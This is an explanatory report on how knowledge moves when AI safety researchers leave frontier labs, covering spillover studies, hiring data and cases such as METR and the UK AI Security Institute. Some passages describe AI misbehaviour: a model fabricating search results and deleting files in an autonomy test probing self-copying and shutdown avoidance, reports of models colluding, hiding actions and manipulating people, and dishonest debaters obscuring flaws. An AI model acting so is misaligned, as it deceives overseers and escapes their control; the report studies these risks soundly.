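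Companies with larger AI pools had only slightly higher sales: the estimated coefficient was 0.005, which means that doubling the pool would go with about 0.35 per cent more sales. Wang and colleagues' main finding, that spillovers from AI are two to three times larger than those from traditional information technology (IT), holds only after scaling for the number of people involved. AI workers make up about 0.2 per cent of the workforce and IT workers about 2 per cent. When both kinds of hiring were included in the same calculation, the coefficient was 0.005 for other IT workers and 0.002 for AI workers. A typical AI hire may well bring more than a typical IT hire, but the total effect of AI hiring on sales was smaller.

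Wang and colleagues also found larger gains when the workers came from companies that had flat hierarchies or ran many quick experiments. Once the analysis included either trait, the AI intensity of the source companies no longer made a detectable difference. When it included both, only a flat hierarchy made a detectable difference. They argue that people in such companies do more varied work and therefore take away more knowledge that is useful elsewhere. In their data, workers hired from these companies had held more roles at once and got slightly larger pay rises when they moved.

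The paper's flatness measure is too shaky to show that frontier labs, which have a reputation for running many experiments with little hierarchy, are ideal places to hire from. The paper's formula divides a company's number of employees by its number of management levels, up to a maximum of 12 levels. A company with 100,000 employees therefore counts as flatter than a start-up with 50, however bureaucratic the larger company is. The reported values of the flatness pool also run from 0 to 12, which looks more like a count of levels than a number of employees per level. The result may reflect the size of the source company as much as how it is organised.

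Because companies choose whom they hire, Wang and colleagues tried two indirect ways of isolating differences in hiring that a company hadn't chosen. One used how strictly the source states enforced noncompetes, and the other used the hiring patterns of the source companies. The estimates stayed positive, at 0.007 and 0.008, though the researchers draw conclusions only about their direction. Most of the comparison is still between companies rather than within one company over time. More than a third of the companies had never hired an AI worker from elsewhere, so part of the result probably reflects the difference between companies that attract such workers and companies that don't.

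For comparison, Wang and colleagues cite an estimate by Prasanna Tambe and Lorin Hitt that companies hiring experienced IT workers from IT-intensive employers gained the equivalent of 20 to 30 per cent of what those employers earned on their own IT investment. That knowledge was easier to reuse because traditional IT systems came with manuals, consultants and standard procedures.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million records to examine what a company's position in the overall network of job moves reveals. It maps job changes between 23,596 listed companies from 2010 to 2022, with separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. It counts a move as an AI move if the job the person left matched one of 213 terms. The broad list includes "logistic regression", "semiconductor"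 and "virtual reality" as well as "reinforcement learning".

AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022, as the top tenth of companies hiring AI workers increased their share of those hires from 55.8 to 73 per cent. Past hiring also helped companies attract more people. Li and colleagues estimate that an American company with twice as many past AI hires as another would make slightly more than twice as many new ones, compared with slightly less than twice as many for other workers. But the leaders changed more often in AI hiring than in other hiring. About 73 per cent of the most central American companies in AI hiring kept that status from one year to the next, compared with about 91 per cent in other hiring.

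Li and colleagues measured centrality with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A company scores highly if it hires many people from other companies that score highly. A rise of one standard deviation in this score was associated with a 2.3 per cent higher enterprise value (roughly the market value of a company's shares and debt, less its cash) the following year. This estimate compares each company with itself over time and adjusts for its assets and number of staff, so it is more convincing than a simple comparison between strong and weak companies. The link with earnings was smaller, at 1.3 per cent, and could be due to chance.

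They then looked at 139 companies whose ranking had jumped sharply between 2013 and 2019, and matched each with a similar company in the same industry and region whose ranking had not. The two groups' values had followed similar paths before the jump. Afterwards, the companies that had jumped were worth about 10 per cent more than their matches, although the margin of error runs from nearly zero to about 20 per cent. Their revenue also rose, but there was no clear rise in earnings or fall in costs relative to revenue.

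That pattern would look the same whether a company had learned something from its hires or had a good new strategy that impressed both investors and job-seekers. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their financial measures don't directly capture knowledge transfer. Their data also stop before most companies had begun using generative AI, and cover only moves between listed companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period, so researchers who left either company don't appear in the network.

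The two studies make it plausible that AI workers' previous employers matter, not just how many AI workers a company has. They don't show how much knowledge an individual brings, and the effects on whole companies are small or uncertain, partly because one hire makes little difference to a listed company with thousands of employees. A single hire from a frontier lab could have a far larger effect on a nonprofit with ten researchers, for better or worse.

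### When an employer pays to keep a researcher

If knowledge leaves with people, employers have a reason to pay them to stay. In *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel* (1983), Ariel Pakes and Shmuel Nitzan worked out when employers should do so. In their model, an employer has an idea for a product and a scientist develops it. By the end of the project, the scientist knows enough to take the result to a competitor or start a competing firm.

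Whether the scientist leaves depends on how much they would gain by taking the knowledge elsewhere and how much the employer would lose as a result. The employer's loss is usually larger, because competition between two companies lowers prices and passes some of the profit on to customers, and the new business also has to pay its own start-up costs. If the scientist would gain $40,000 by leaving and the employer would lose $70,000, the employer pays a bonus between those amounts and the scientist stays, which leaves both better off than a departure would.

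Pakes and Nitzan point out that the employer can recover the cost of the bonus in advance. Suppose the scientist could earn $100,000 a year in another job. The employer offers $60,000 in the first year and $140,000 in the second, provided the scientist stays. Over the two years the scientist earns the usual $200,000 and has no reason to leave. The bonus could be a stock option, which gains value as the knowledge does. Two decades later, Møen found this pattern of low pay followed by high pay in Norwegian wages. The employer can't recover the full bonus if the knowledge is so valuable that the first year's wage would have to fall below zero. The scientist then earns more than the market rate, but still stays.

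In the model, scientists do leave when they gain more than their employer loses. This can happen when other companies are about to make the same discovery, because the employer will lose its monopoly anyway and a departing scientist takes business mainly from those other companies. Pakes and Nitzan thought this might explain why so many people left semiconductor firms to found new ones. It can also happen when a project produces a discovery the employer has no good use for, since the employer loses little if the scientist develops it elsewhere.

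The argument depends on the employer being able to promise future pay. In *Productivity Spillovers Through Labor Mobility*, Heggedal, Moen and Preugschat model a market in which companies can either innovate or hire a worker from a company that already has. If innovators can commit to long-term wages, they take full account of the benefit to others. If they can't, the market produces too little innovation and too much imitation.

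Safety know-how will often resemble a discovery for which the employer has no good use. A lab may lose little revenue if someone else learns why a particular monitoring method failed, so it has little commercial reason to pay a large sum to keep the person who knows. The model also assumes that scientists care only about money, which is untrue of some safety researchers. Someone who leaves because they distrust their employer may turn down a bonus that would have persuaded others to stay.

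### Three bids for one safety researcher

The following example applies this reasoning, using invented figures. A safety researcher at a frontier lab has spent two years learning which ways of monitoring AI agents fail. That lab, a rival lab and a nonprofit each want to employ the researcher for the coming year.

Either lab would get $500,000 worth of work from the researcher's general skills. The rival would gain another $200,000 from the know-how, because it could avoid repeating the failed experiments. The current lab has already learned these lessons, but would lose $100,000 in business if the rival learned them too. It would therefore pay up to $600,000 to keep the researcher, while the rival would pay up to $700,000. The nonprofit would publish everything it could for free. Its work would be worth $3 million to other labs, researchers and the public, but it can only offer the $250,000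 its donors have given for the post.

| Employer | Most it can or will pay | Benefit to people who don't pay for it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current lab | $600,000 | $0 |
| Rival lab | $700,000 | $200,000 |
| Nonprofit | $250,000 | $3,000,000 |

The rival wins by offering slightly more than $600,000, at which point the current lab drops out. This follows Pakes and Nitzan's rule, because the know-how is worth more to the rival than its departure costs the current lab. If the current lab stood to lose $300,000 instead of $100,000, it would pay up to $800,000 and the researcher would stay. The $3 million doesn't affect the result in either case, because it is spread among thousands of people who aren't bidding.

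The researcher can still choose the nonprofit, in effect donating about $350,000 a year. In this example, if the researcher joins the rival, the rival gets work worth $700,000, the old lab loses $100,000 and the public gains $200,000, for a net gain of $800,000. The researcher's work at the nonprofit is worth $3 million, so choosing the nonprofit leaves society $2.2 million better off. Donors could achieve the same result by raising the nonprofit's offer to just over $700,000, less than a quarter of what the work is worth to others. But they would first have to know that this researcher's knowledge was so valuable, which is hard to judge because of Arrow's problem of buying information unseen.

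The result depends heavily on the $3 million figure. If the current lab planned to publish the same findings in six months, the move would provide only that much of a head start. If the researcher could not legally share the most useful part, or the nonprofit lacked the computing power to build on it, the benefit could easily fall below the $800,000 available at the rival. The financial sacrifice can also be much larger than in the example. Wang and colleagues cite reports that Meta offered leading AI researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million in 2025. Few safety researchers will receive such offers, but the offers show how much a company will pay when it expects to earn the money back.

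### What carries over to research that is given away

The most transferable finding is that people use knowledge from a place once they work with someone who came from there. It appears in semiconductor patents and Norwegian factories, and it agrees with what happened to citations when star medical scientists moved. There is no obvious reason it would not also hold at a nonprofit. Song, Almeida and Wu's conditions probably also apply, since they concern how a group learns rather than how it makes money.

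The effect sizes in the company studies don't carry over to safety nonprofits. A sales coefficient is meaningless for an organisation that sells nothing, and a patent count would miss most of what a safety group produces. The studies also measure only what the hiring employer gains, but when a nonprofit publishes its methods, most of the benefit goes to people outside it, including the frontier labs.

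Companies also have resources that help them use what a new employee knows. A bank that hires a machine-learning engineer already has customers, data and a reason to deploy the engineer's work. A researcher who leaves a lab knowing how to catch misbehaviour in an unreleased model may join a nonprofit that has neither the model nor its logs. Some of that knowledge will then go unused, however willing the researcher is to share it.

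Møen's wage argument changes most when researchers leave for nonprofits. Between companies, an engineer who accepted low pay while learning later earns a higher wage from an employer that wants the knowledge, so a good part of the apparent spillover is knowledge the new employer pays for. It isn't clear that safety researchers at frontier labs ever accept low pay, although even a very high salary can be a discount if a competitor would have paid more. Either way, a researcher who takes a pay cut to join a nonprofit doesn't collect the full return on their knowledge, and the people who use the published work pay nothing. These moves come closest to a true spillover, but because the researcher isn't paid for the full benefit, a market in which people take the best offer will produce too few of them.

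## Where have departing safety researchers gone?

Safety researchers who leave a frontier lab often go to another lab or to a new company that aims to become one. Fewer of the well-documented moves are to nonprofits, government institutes or universities, and some people leave AI altogether. Nobody appears to have systematically counted where safety researchers go, so the evidence comes from personal announcements, press reports and a data set that covers all kinds of AI researchers.

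### From one lab to another

According to Fortune (2024), siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, both executives at OpenAI, left in 2020 because they thought it was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Several colleagues joined them in founding Anthropic. The company started with no product, but within a few years it was training some of the most capable models in the world and had become the main beneficiary when safety staff grew unhappy at OpenAI.

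The next large wave came in 2024. In May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had jointly led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Leike went to Anthropic. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, estimated that departures had reduced the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, from about 30 people to about 16.

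Kokotajlo gave the numbers in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), and they seem to be an insider's recollection. The article cites no staff list, and the total depends on whose work counts as AGI safety. But it names ten people besides Kokotajlo who left, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety record without offering a different figure. OpenAI also had other staff working on the safety of its existing models, so the estimate doesn't mean it had lost half its safety work.

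Kokotajlo suspected that many people had left because they shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unprepared for it, but said he couldn't speak for all of them. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder on Goldman's list, gave a different reason. He wrote that he wanted to get back to hands-on technical work, and that the company's leaders had been very committed to alignment research.

Schulman chose Anthropic for that work and left after about five months. In February 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he was moving to the company now called Thinking Machines Lab. Lilian Weng, a former head of safety systems at OpenAI, co-founded that company. She has since left, the fourth co-founder to do so within a year, according to *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026). Researchers have also continued to move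 from OpenAI to Anthropic. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at OpenAI, did so in January 2026, according to *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026).

When a researcher moves between labs, outside researchers don't automatically learn anything. Schulman worked for three AI companies in about half a year, but any new colleagues he taught had confidentiality duties of their own. Outsiders gain only if the new employer publishes more than the old one would have, or lets its staff talk more freely. That may sometimes be true of moves to Anthropic, which publishes a good deal of safety work, but nobody seems to have checked whether researchers' ideas are published sooner after they switch labs.

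New companies are often a similar case. TechCrunch's *The OpenAI mafia* lists 18 startups founded by former OpenAI employees, many of them in fields such as robotics, search and education. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, listed at a valuation of $32 billion, is the one most plainly about safety. It aims to build a superintelligent system itself, so it resembles a future rival to the labs more than an outside research group. A startup that sells monitoring tools or tests other companies' models would be a better route for safety know-how, but such companies attract less press.

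### Two moves to METR

The departures of July to October 2026 brought more people into outside research. The first was at OpenAI, where Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July as the company put its safety and research teams under one leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Researchers from two different labs then left for the nonprofit METR. The last departures came in October, when OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

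Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August. He explained his decision on 11 September in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He did so earlier than planned because another Anthropic researcher had resigned publicly that week.

Benton argues that falling behind competitors is so damaging to a frontier lab that every lab spends too little on safety, even those whose staff are frightened by what they are building. Benton thinks that holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win, given that the companies are trying to go much faster. The technology to do this could be built, but governments lack the political will, and companies that agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law. Benton doubts that the will can develop "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". A lab could lose control of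 its systems without the public ever finding out.

METR appealed to Benton because the companies' incentives may shift if it shows that independent checks on AI companies are possible. Benton also wants labs to disclose how fast their models are improving, to face stricter rules on reporting incidents and near-misses, and to let outsiders assess whether they meet minimum safety standards. Benton doesn't single out Anthropic for blame in the essay, but says luck is part of the reason Anthropic hasn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face.

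The essay is about letting outsiders see into the labs and doesn't discuss taking research methods to METR. Benton's inside knowledge could still be useful there, since someone who has worked on a lab's safety team has a better idea of which records to ask for and which answers are incomplete.

Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team at about the same time and announced his departure on X three weeks later. In *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that the decision surprised some of his friends and family because he had enjoyed the job. He had also turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

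Engels's main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. He thought this could bring enormous benefits if done safely, but that nobody yet knew how to do so. Models had recently colluded with each other, broken into companies, hidden what they were doing and manipulated people. These incidents worried him because they showed that current systems were not aligned well enough to be trusted to build the next ones, though he didn't consider the individual incidents especially dangerous. He gave no precise probability of serious harm within five years, but considered it high enough to make this the most pressing problem in the world.

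At METR, Engels plans to study how misalignment arises during training, test whether existing safeguards are adequate, and examine whether the industry is on course to solve the problem. This is close to his old job at DeepMind, which *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile on the MATS fellowship's website, describes as alignment stress testing and the science of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. He can therefore apply much of what he learned there directly, within the limits of what he may disclose.

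Researchers who leave a lab usually lose access to its models, but those who join METR may keep some of it. *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on Engels's move, says that on 12 September Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to its models at the level its own employees have. However, METR's access to unreleased models was still restricted when it studied Anthropic that autumn.

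Bilal Chughtai, a colleague of Engels's on safety and alignment at DeepMind, also resigned in September. Chughtai shared the concern that models were improving faster than anyone was learning to align them, but chose a role helping more people work effectively on catastrophic AI risk. Someone who leaves for such a role does less research directly, but could teach many newcomers how to judge which problems matter.

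Departing safety researchers have been joining nonprofits for years, and some have founded them. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and started the evaluation project that became METR. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop.

### Governments and universities

Government institutes have recruited a few senior people. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Paul Christiano, who had led a team on aligning language models at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. He had left OpenAI in January 2021 and founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, so his inside knowledge of the lab was three years old when he joined the government.

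Some of the clearest examples of researchers moving to universities are professors returning to their posts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson spent two years on leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on safety at OpenAI, and went back in 2024. David Duvenaud led a team at Anthropic that tested models for misalignment, then returned to the University of Toronto. A younger researcher without a professorship would have to compete for one, possibly with few publications after several years of confidential work.

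### Leaving over safety without having worked on it

News reports often group departing safety researchers with people who left for safety-related reasons or who left in the same week. In February 2026, Tech Brew's *One exit after another* counted at least four senior departures from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI within days. Only one of the four people it describes, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, left a safety research post. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI over its decision to put adverts in ChatGPT. The other two, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, were xAI co-founders who posted friendly farewells.

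Sharma planned to become "invisible" and then study poetry. If he kept to that plan, all that outside research gained from his departure was the two-page letter he published. CNN (2026) noted that the letter made only vague references to the company.

In the same week, news broke that OpenAI had dissolved its mission alignment team, which was meant to keep the company's development of AGI true to its founding purpose. The team's members stayed at OpenAI. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the six or seven people had moved to other parts of the company and were doing similar work.

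The most widely read resignation of 2026 also came from someone outside safety research. Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic, and his post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he accused both of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. He worked on pretraining at both companies, according to 凤凰网. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and research on it mostly makes models more capable.

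Coxon nevertheless left over AI safety concerns, and he gave up money to do so. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares did not begin to vest until six, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make it do so.

BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that he was also leaving the industry altogether. If he had joined an outside group, he could have helped it judge how quickly the labs were likely to improve their models, but there is less reason to think he could have told it which monitoring methods fail.

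### More people probably go in than come out

Researchers also move from outside research to the labs, as Balesni and Wang did. Engels worked on interpretability as a PhD student in the physicist Max Tegmark's group before he joined DeepMind. No one seems to have counted the safety researchers moving in each direction, which would show whether outside research gains or loses people overall.

The best current figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports its finding that, of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. The other 40 per cent includes everyone who went to startups, other technology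 companies, universities, nonprofits or retirement, and presumably only a small part of that group went into outside safety research.

Zeki also compared how many people each lab hired with how many it lost. The last column of this table adds a calculation that assumes everyone who left a lab joined outside research. It gives the largest share of the lab's hires that could come from outside research without causing outside research a net loss of people.

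| Lab | Period | Hires per departure | Break-even share of hires |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 | 50% |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 | 33% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 | 18% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 | 5% |

Most leavers don't join outside research, so the true break-even points are much lower. At DeepMind, 60 per cent of leavers went to three competitors. Even if all the others had joined outside research, outside research would have lost people overall if it had supplied more than a fifth of DeepMind's hires.

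These ratios cover all kinds of AI research, and safety teams may hire and lose people at different rates. But if Anthropic's safety teams grew roughly as fast as the rest of the company, outside research would have lost more people to them than it gained, even if it supplied only one in twenty of their hires. It very likely supplied more, because many people first work on safety at universities and nonprofits. Outside research therefore probably loses people to the labs on balance, although it can still grow if enough newcomers enter the field.

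Little direct data exists on the inflow. One hand count of about 650 people who had completed AI safety fellowships found around 30 of them, or 4.5 per cent, working at frontier labs. The count left out anyone on a lab's safety team, and the number of those people would settle the question.

A small number of researchers coming back from the labs could plausibly bring outside research more unpublished knowledge than a larger number took away. Engels took skills to DeepMind that his old university research group still had and had probably published, and he later took experience to METR that few people outside the labs could have had. Kokotajlo, who regretted not leaving OpenAI sooner, also said he had "learned a bunch of useful stuff there". Meanwhile, the labs still have the daily work of everyone who stayed.

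Secrecy makes departing researchers valuable, and it may also encourage some of them to leave. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one it lost; it now hires about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with tighter publishing rules, which may have made the lab less attractive to people who wanted to do open research. But current and former staff also told Nolan about low morale, aggressive offers from competitors and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Researchers who leave for those shares take their knowledge to another lab.

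### Who is missing from the record

Public announcements are a biased sample of departures. People who resign in protest have a reason to explain why, and journalists have a reason to cover them. Famous researchers get coverage wherever they go. A junior safety researcher who joins a university group may leave no trace beyond an updated profile page, so the public record could well understate moves to outside research. It probably also understates moves by people who worry that speaking publicly would cause trouble with a former employer.

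Job titles are a poor guide to what departing staff know. CNN described Sharma as the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, and Anthropic responded that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. BNN Bloomberg's web page title called Coxon an "Anthropic safety exec", even though he worked on pretraining. Zeki's data have a related problem because they include people titled "member of technical staff". Labs give that title to people doing many kinds of work, so it doesn't show whether someone tests models for deception or makes them run faster.

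No lab publishes a register of departing safety staff, and no outside body keeps one. Papers' author lists could partly substitute for a register. Zeki's analysis of AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had since left DeepMind. Someone could do the same for the labs' safety papers and record each author's next employer, which would give the first real count of destinations. The count would miss researchers who never published while at a lab, and they may have the most unpublished knowledge.

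## What have leavers changed in outside research?

Leavers have founded or redirected several of the best-known outside safety groups, and some of those groups' work has changed how the labs operate. It is much harder to show that this work depended on unpublished know-how. In the best-documented cases, outsiders could read about the methods before the researcher left. The researcher mostly contributed a firm view of what to work on and the standing to attract money, staff and access to models.

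### How to tell whether a leaver made the difference

Suppose a nonprofit hires someone from a lab and publishes a new way of testing models a year later. The new employee deserves credit only if the group would otherwise have developed the method later, less well or not at all.

Comparing the group with similar groups that hired nobody from a lab would give the most convincing evidence. If those groups came up with the same test in the same year, the idea probably didn't depend on the hire. But outside safety research has few groups of any one kind, and leavers may prefer to join groups that are already doing well.

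Dates are easier to get, and they are more useful for ruling out a transfer than for proving one. If a method was published before its inventor resigned, outsiders could have learned it from the paper. If a group changes direction a few months after someone joins, that person may have caused the change, or the group may have hired them to carry out a plan it already had.

Citations don't capture unwritten know-how, and a citation of a paper that a leaver wrote at the lab is evidence that publishing spreads knowledge, whether or not the author left. Interviews can reveal unwritten know-how, particularly if new colleagues describe what they learned and from whom. But founders may overestimate their own role, and confidentiality duties may prevent them from sharing the most interesting details.

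No study seems to have applied these tests to AI safety. The evidence consists of scattered dates, papers and personal accounts, and is most complete for METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### From OpenAI to METR

At OpenAI, Beth Barnes checked code-writing models for misalignment before their release and tested ways for people to supervise AI on difficult work, according to her METR staff profile, *Beth Barnes*. OpenAI published some of its testing. Barnes was one of many co-authors on *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the company's Codex model.

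Before Barnes left in summer 2022 for Paul Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), she had also publicly told outsiders what she thought they should work on. In *Call for research on evaluating alignment (funding + advice available)*, she offered to fund people to look for misalignment in existing models and wrote that they wouldn't need much machine learning experience. She also advised the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt on *Measuring and forecasting risks*, a call for proposals on a similar theme.

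Other people were already testing models for dangerous abilities. According to Barnes (2023), in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, most were building cheap, automated benchmarks to detect precursors of danger. ARC instead wanted to examine a single model at length to determine whether it could cause a catastrophe.

The concrete threshold ARC's team chose was whether someone could get a model to copy itself to new servers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The team wrote a small program that let a language model run commands on a server, hand subtasks to new copies of itself and write out its reasoning. One task was to edit that program so that it always showed the model how much more text the model could take in. The team tried this on text-davinci-003, then among the most capable public models. It split up the task sensibly and searched the right file, but when the search returned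 nothing, it made up matches and summarized them. Barnes wasn't very worried about the model because it also tended to delete all the files on its own server.

A determined outsider could have run much the same test, since OpenAI sold access to the model. ARC's advantage was a clear idea of which failures would count as a warning, and staff willing to spend a long time looking for them. Barnes thought university researchers had less reason to do this, because building a good test involves a lot of dull work and they can get a fair share of the academic credit for a mediocre one.

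Barnes does seem to have learned at OpenAI to distrust easy measurements. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), she recalled that people had badly misunderstood the questions in surveys and in OpenAI's experiments with human debaters. Her team later found similar problems in tests it had designed for AI models. A research engineer from Anthropic scored zero on one task after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that didn't work. A model's low score might be just as uninformative. This practical knowledge is useful, but a psychologist with enough survey experience could probably have supplied it too.

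The ARC project became METR, which based its best-known method on such human trials. Its staff paid skilled people to attempt a wide range of computer tasks, timed them, and found the task length at which a model succeeded half the time. *The most important graph in AI right now* (2025), an interview with Barnes, reports a length of about an hour for the best models of early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave doubling times from three months to a year.

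Barnes had left OpenAI more than two years earlier by then, and METR's team had created the tasks and collected the human times itself, so it would be odd to call this a method that somebody carried out of a lab. A fair test of Barnes's influence would compare METR with an evaluation group whose founders had never worked at a frontier lab, to see which began timing people on tasks first and why.

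### What a lab will agree to

METR's staff also influenced the labs' rules. A responsible scaling policy is a company's commitment to stop building or releasing more capable models if tests show a certain level of danger before the company has adequate safeguards. Barnes told Filan that she, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk had been working since late 2022 on what labs should promise. She said the emphasis on red lines "was mostly an idea that came from us", but allowed that Anthropic, which published the first of these policies, may have developed some of it independently. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions, and at the Seoul summit in 2024 more companies agreed to write one.

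If Barnes is right, two former OpenAI researchers and a colleague helped change how several companies describe their limits. The order of events fits this account, but Barnes is among the people with the most reason to remember it that way, and Anthropic's staff might divide the credit differently.

The project needed a good understanding of how labs make decisions, but much of that seems to have come after Barnes left OpenAI. The group first hoped to write a single standard specifying which safeguards a company needed in each situation, but found that the same rule could be cheap for one lab and very expensive for another. Google, for example, already had teams and isolated machines for protecting Gmail data, while OpenAI would have had to build something similar from scratch. Allowing for every such difference made a rule too complicated, and a simple rule was far stricter than necessary.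 The group settled on letting each lab set its own red lines, hoping that outside pressure would tighten them over time.

Barnes's group learned what the labs could accept by talking to them, since years at OpenAI could not have taught Barnes what security would cost Google. Knowing whom to ask and having the labs' trust helped, but an equally patient outsider might eventually have learned the same things if the labs had kept answering.

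### Debate at a government institute

Geoffrey Irving's main contribution was also public long before he entered government. In 2018, while at OpenAI, he and two colleagues, Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person judges the debate. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole answer, because each debater can keep narrowing the argument to a smaller point where the other is wrong. A dispute over a large piece of software might come down to which version of a library is installed, which the judge can look up.

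The idea's weakness was also public. In 2020 Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which had turned up in experiments. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that the honest debater can't find the mistake, even if both know there is one. Knowledge of what doesn't work often stays inside a lab. Because Barnes published this problem, anyone could work on it without having to rediscover it, and theorists have done so ever since.

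Irving joined AISI in April 2024 and explained the decision in *Why I joined AISI*. At the time, most of the institute's technical work was testing models for dangerous abilities and checking whether safeguards held. Before accepting the job, he asked what he would do there if others were already handling evaluations. Someone replied, "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He soon spent most of his time on safety cases for loss of control.

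The institute's plans changed in the same direction. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* announced projects to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. In May 2025, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, with Irving as a co-author, worked through an example. A developer who had trained a model through debate would have to defend four claims:

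- The training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the players are good at it.
- The model will behave in much the same way once it is in use.
- Being correct most of the time is enough for the model to be safe in that use.

Nobody can yet defend all four. The alignment team's research agenda, which UK AISI published at about the same time, lists the missing pieces as work for other people. The team planned to state each one as a problem in an existing field, such as complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem needs), and pay specialists who had never worked on alignment to solve it. It judged that the existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists.

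Funding followed when the institute's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* later reported that the project had £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI, and had received more than 800 applications. The successful applicants included economists at Yale and MIT who study incentives, and researchers at Stanford who want to make the outcome of training more predictable.

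This is the clearest before-and-after contrast in any of the cases, but it doesn't show what would have happened without Irving. AISI was a few months old when he arrived, and a new institute with money to spend was bound to take up new subjects. Engineers in other industries had used safety cases for decades, and in 2022 Barnes's group at ARC had considered asking labs for them. University researchers were running experiments on debate by 2023. AISI might well have turned to safety cases under a different chief scientist, though it seems less likely that it would have chosen debate for its first detailed example.

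Irving therefore mostly carried over a priority, which was to find theoretical guarantees for methods such as debate, and a standard of evidence. Under that standard, a developer should set out the full argument for a model's safety, including the parts that nobody knows how to prove. He may also have known better than most people which approaches had disappointed the labs, but neither he nor AISI has published anything identifying a result that depended on that knowledge.

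AISI shortlisted 101 proposals for the 60 grants, so 41 good ones were not funded. Comparing what the two groups publish over the next few years would give a decent estimate of what the programme achieved. It would be less useful for estimating Irving's contribution, because he was one of many people who helped create the programme.

### What universities did with the problem

As far as their papers show, the researchers in the best university example learned about the problem from published research and co-authors, without hiring anyone who had left a lab.

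Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate so that obfuscation would no longer help a debater win. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover then has to pick a subclaim whose estimate is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw either, it has no good choice and tends to lose. The method works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly.

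The paper's first version had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using the probability of a subclaim given others, while the corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors of the version dated July 2026.

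In October the three of them published a simpler protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Alice claims that most papers in a field support a certain method, and she puts the share at two-thirds. If no more than half do, she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, the difference between two-thirds and a half. Bob picks a paper at random from those she counts as supporting her. His chance of picking one she misdescribed is at least a sixth divided by two-thirds, or one in four.

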